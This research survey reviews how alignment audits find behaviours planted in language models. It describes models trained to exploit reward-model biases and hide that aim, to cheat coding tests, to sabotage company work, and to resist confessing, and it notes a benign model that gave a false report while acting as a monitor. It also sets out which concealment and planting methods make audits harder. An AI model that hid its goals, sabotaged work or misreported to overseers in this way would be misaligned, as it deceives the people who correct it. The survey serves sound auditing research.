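There is also evidence against the assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Engels and colleagues, who argue that some features of language models need more than one dimension. For instance, if a model stored the months of the year as points on a circle, no single direction would represent "month", and an autoencoder might split the circle into a dozen unrelated latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite a proposal that attention confines activations to shapes with flat sides and corners. They hope to build synthetic data of both kinds, but expect scoring an autoencoder on curved features to be difficult.

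Real activations can also differ from synthetic ones in simpler ways. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that some networks add a large, nearly constant offset to every activation. At the start of training, a latent that points away from this offset can't fire on any input, so it gets no signal to learn from. The same settings left 72% of latents dead on the protein model AlphaFold3 and almost none on GPT-2. SynthSAEBench adds an offset of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28, so it hardly tests for this problem. This matters little for language models, where Simon and colleagues could always train autoencoders without dead latents. In other networks, subtracting the average activation beforehand removed the deaths that the offset caused.

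Some of the synthetic results remain useful even if the assumption fails. One example is enough to show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well but recover their features poorly, and the synthetic data provide one whether or not real activations look the same. The objection that SCR ranks a perfect autoencoder below imperfect ones also needs only one example.

Rankings of architectures depend much more on whether the synthetic activations resemble real ones. A high MCC would mean that a method is good at separating sums of directions, but a language model's activations may not be built that way. A low score would be a bad sign for a method that looks for fixed directions, because the data is easy, but a method designed for circles or other shapes could fail on SynthSAEBench and still work on a real model.

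## Scoring an audit of a language model with a planted hidden behaviour

In an auditing test, the builders train a language model to have a tendency or aim, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests, and then train it not to admit this. The auditor, a person or an AI agent, must describe the behaviour in words. The auditor can talk to the model and often has interpretability tools. Researchers call the models built for such tests "model organisms".

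Auditing differs from recovering a trigger because the auditor has to work out what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which the defenders in ToxScreen already knew. Many of the planted behaviours need no trigger and show up in ordinary conversation. Examples of these may be easy to find, but the auditor still has to distinguish the pattern from the model's other oddities.

### The first auditing game

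In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams of people investigate a language model that deliberately exploited mistaken preferences in reward models and concealed that it did so. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the reward model has a mistaken preference, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

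Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. Fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, taught it to exploit the biases and hide its aim.
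3. Further training taught it to withstand questioning. This fits the aim, because one supposed bias is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

To check that they had planted a general aim rather than a list of habits, the builders left five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these biases but never practised exploiting them. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the model also exploited these five when the second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Training the model to imitate good examples didn't have this effect, so builders who skip the check may mistake a set of habits for a general aim.

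*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, reports that three of the four teams found the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that teams did so by inspecting which latents of a sparse autoencoder were active. That autoencoder had an advantage, because its training data included the synthetic documents. In the replication, a standard autoencoder still had a latent that fired wherever the model exploited a bias, but the latent also fired on chemistry. The replication's builders did not run an auditing game, so they were unsure whether finding this latent would have helped a team.

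Marks and colleagues also got information out of the model by changing its role. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it completed a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the third stage.

Once a team has learned the hidden behaviour, it can't repeat the audit, so it is hard to compare tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore had an AI agent do the audit. The agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fix on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

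### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one makes the model give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally.

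The builders planted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript* training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. *Document* training used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

The resulting models often revealed their hidden behaviour when asked about it. To prevent this, the builders instructed a separate language model to play PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour and collected its confessions. They had the confessions rewritten to reveal nothing and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stronger version of this training, KTO, also made the original confessions less likely. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four models per behaviour. The builders tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every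 model showed the behaviour more strongly than Llama did without this training.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. Another language model compares them with the true description, and the audit succeeds if any of the ten matches. This rule is generous, since nine predictions can be wrong. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on clean models, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

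Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
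| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. Prefilling forces the first words of its answer. In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, here one that separates honest from dishonest answers.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, those with document training and the weaker concealment training. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

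Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where the agent recognised a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with automated prefilling, and in as many with text completion. This model was one of 12 that the builders had used to tune their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how much autoencoders help.

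How a model was trained affected success as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had transcript training and the stronger concealment training. On the hardest models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Automated text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Raw text resembles the training documents in format, so the tool may be reproducing those documents more than exposing the behaviour.

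### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten predictions. In another, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often didn't improve the agent's performance. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

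One reason is that the agent underuses its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Automation helps because it takes these choices away from the agent.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these faults. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs its questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

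An agent may fail to describe the hidden behaviour correctly even when it has good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handles only the test cases. The autoencoder's output for this model included a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who already knows the answer can easily see the connection, so the second kind of tool test overstates how much the output would help someone who doesn't know it.

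### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A tool can also succeed by detecting how the builders planted the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned on a single subject. They found that the subject could be read from the models' activations even on unrelated text. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original, as some trojan detectors do:

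1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the activations halfway through the network at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. For token position *j*, this gives the direction δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).
3. Translate each direction into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which words the model then predicts.
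4. Add a multiple of the direction to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist.
5. Give the results to an AI agent, which describes what the fine-tuning was for. A grader scores the description from 1 to 5.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the third step produced words such as "Culinary", and the fourth turned the joke into something like a baking manual. The table shows how well the agent did on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A grade of 2 generally requires identifying the broad subject, and higher grades require details.

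| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's:

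h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

where P projects onto δ and I leaves a vector unchanged. The fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its own training data. In two of three models, it got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace is a side effect of narrow training. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

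Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. But Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline at the lowest ratio, also absorbed fewer of the false facts the builders wanted to plant.

A good audit score may therefore show only that a tool can identify the subject of recent fine-tuning. The word "Culinary" doesn't show that the model believes false things about cakes, and a model trained on correct recipes might well produce the same word. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls for trojans, which used the same prompts with normal answers, would help here too. An auditor of a commercial model can't count on such traces, because its developers trained it on many subjects.

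### Which ways of planting are harder to audit

AuditBench suggests that models are easier to audit when the behaviour was trained in with documents rather than transcripts. But its builders didn't make the behaviours equally strong across versions, which may explain part of the difference. To control for strength, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that a given quirk appeared about equally often under all of them.

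The results still varied widely, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. One method fairly consistently produced models that were hard to audit. It altered examples in the original DPO stage, in which the developers had turned the base model into a chatbot, so the model learned the quirk along with its other behaviours. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident, but it requires the developers' training data.

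Szablewski and colleagues also made quirks hard to find with a less demanding method, training a clean model to imitate the answers of a model that already had the quirk. They then looked for the quirk using activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. The rate was only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk through DPO. Quirks may be harder to find in imitators because they learn from ordinary-looking answers and never see the unnatural data used to train the original model.

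Szablewski and colleagues also disagree with Minder and colleagues about the effect of mixing in unrelated data. With equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the success of activation oracles fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The studies used partly different tools, which may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant, whereas in Minder and colleagues' experiment the unrelated data sometimes weakened the planted beliefs along with the traces.

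The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. Marks and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO. The two models respond differently to changes of role, but they also differ in other ways, so their different responses can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. Neither AuditBench nor the suite by Szablewski and colleagues uses reinforcement learning to plant behaviours.

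#### Damage from planting

Planting can also make an audit unrealistically hard. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule, for instance about which cars to buy. The models' builders had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and some gave no explanation when asked for one. Their score for natural-looking reasoning was less than half the original model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with DPO, which largely fixed these problems. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations into words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. A tool's failure on the published versions may therefore be partly due to the damage done by their training.

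The direction of this relationship varies. Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. A similar tool uncovered more of this racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of a planted gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a model's general performance can affect an audit.

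To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

In one model, *q* = 0.8 left the planted bias about as strong as before, while *q* = 0.6 or lower made it too weak. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible to remove readable traces, but the medical models had almost none.

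### Behaviours that nobody planted for the test

These scores do not directly measure whether the same tools find unplanted behaviours in models that people use. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama already had oddities, but AuditBench gives no credit for reporting them.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses behaviour that Chinese developers trained into their public models for their own reasons. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The study tested ways to detect the false answers and elicit true ones. For detection, asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. The best elicitation methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

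This is encouraging for methods that detect lies or draw out knowledge on a given subject. But the researchers already knew which subjects the models censor, so the study doesn't test the hardest part of an audit, which is finding out what to ask about.

Anthropic tested a lightweight version of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, largely using records of real internal tasks. They also included two benign versions, whereas AuditBench has none. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to study the results.

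The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen 1 time in 32 by random guessing. The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these were outnumbered by thousands of others when it combined the results. The researcher found those two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

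The test was made easier by the saboteurs' lack of training in hiding what they did. But it was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign versions misbehaved more than the publicly released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues write that the scores alone would otherwise have exposed all three saboteurs.

During the audit, one of the benign versions also gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, although nobody had planted this behaviour. The researcher looked for further clear examples of sabotage in the benign models but could not substantiate any, so he could not tell whether the report was an isolated error or part of a pattern.
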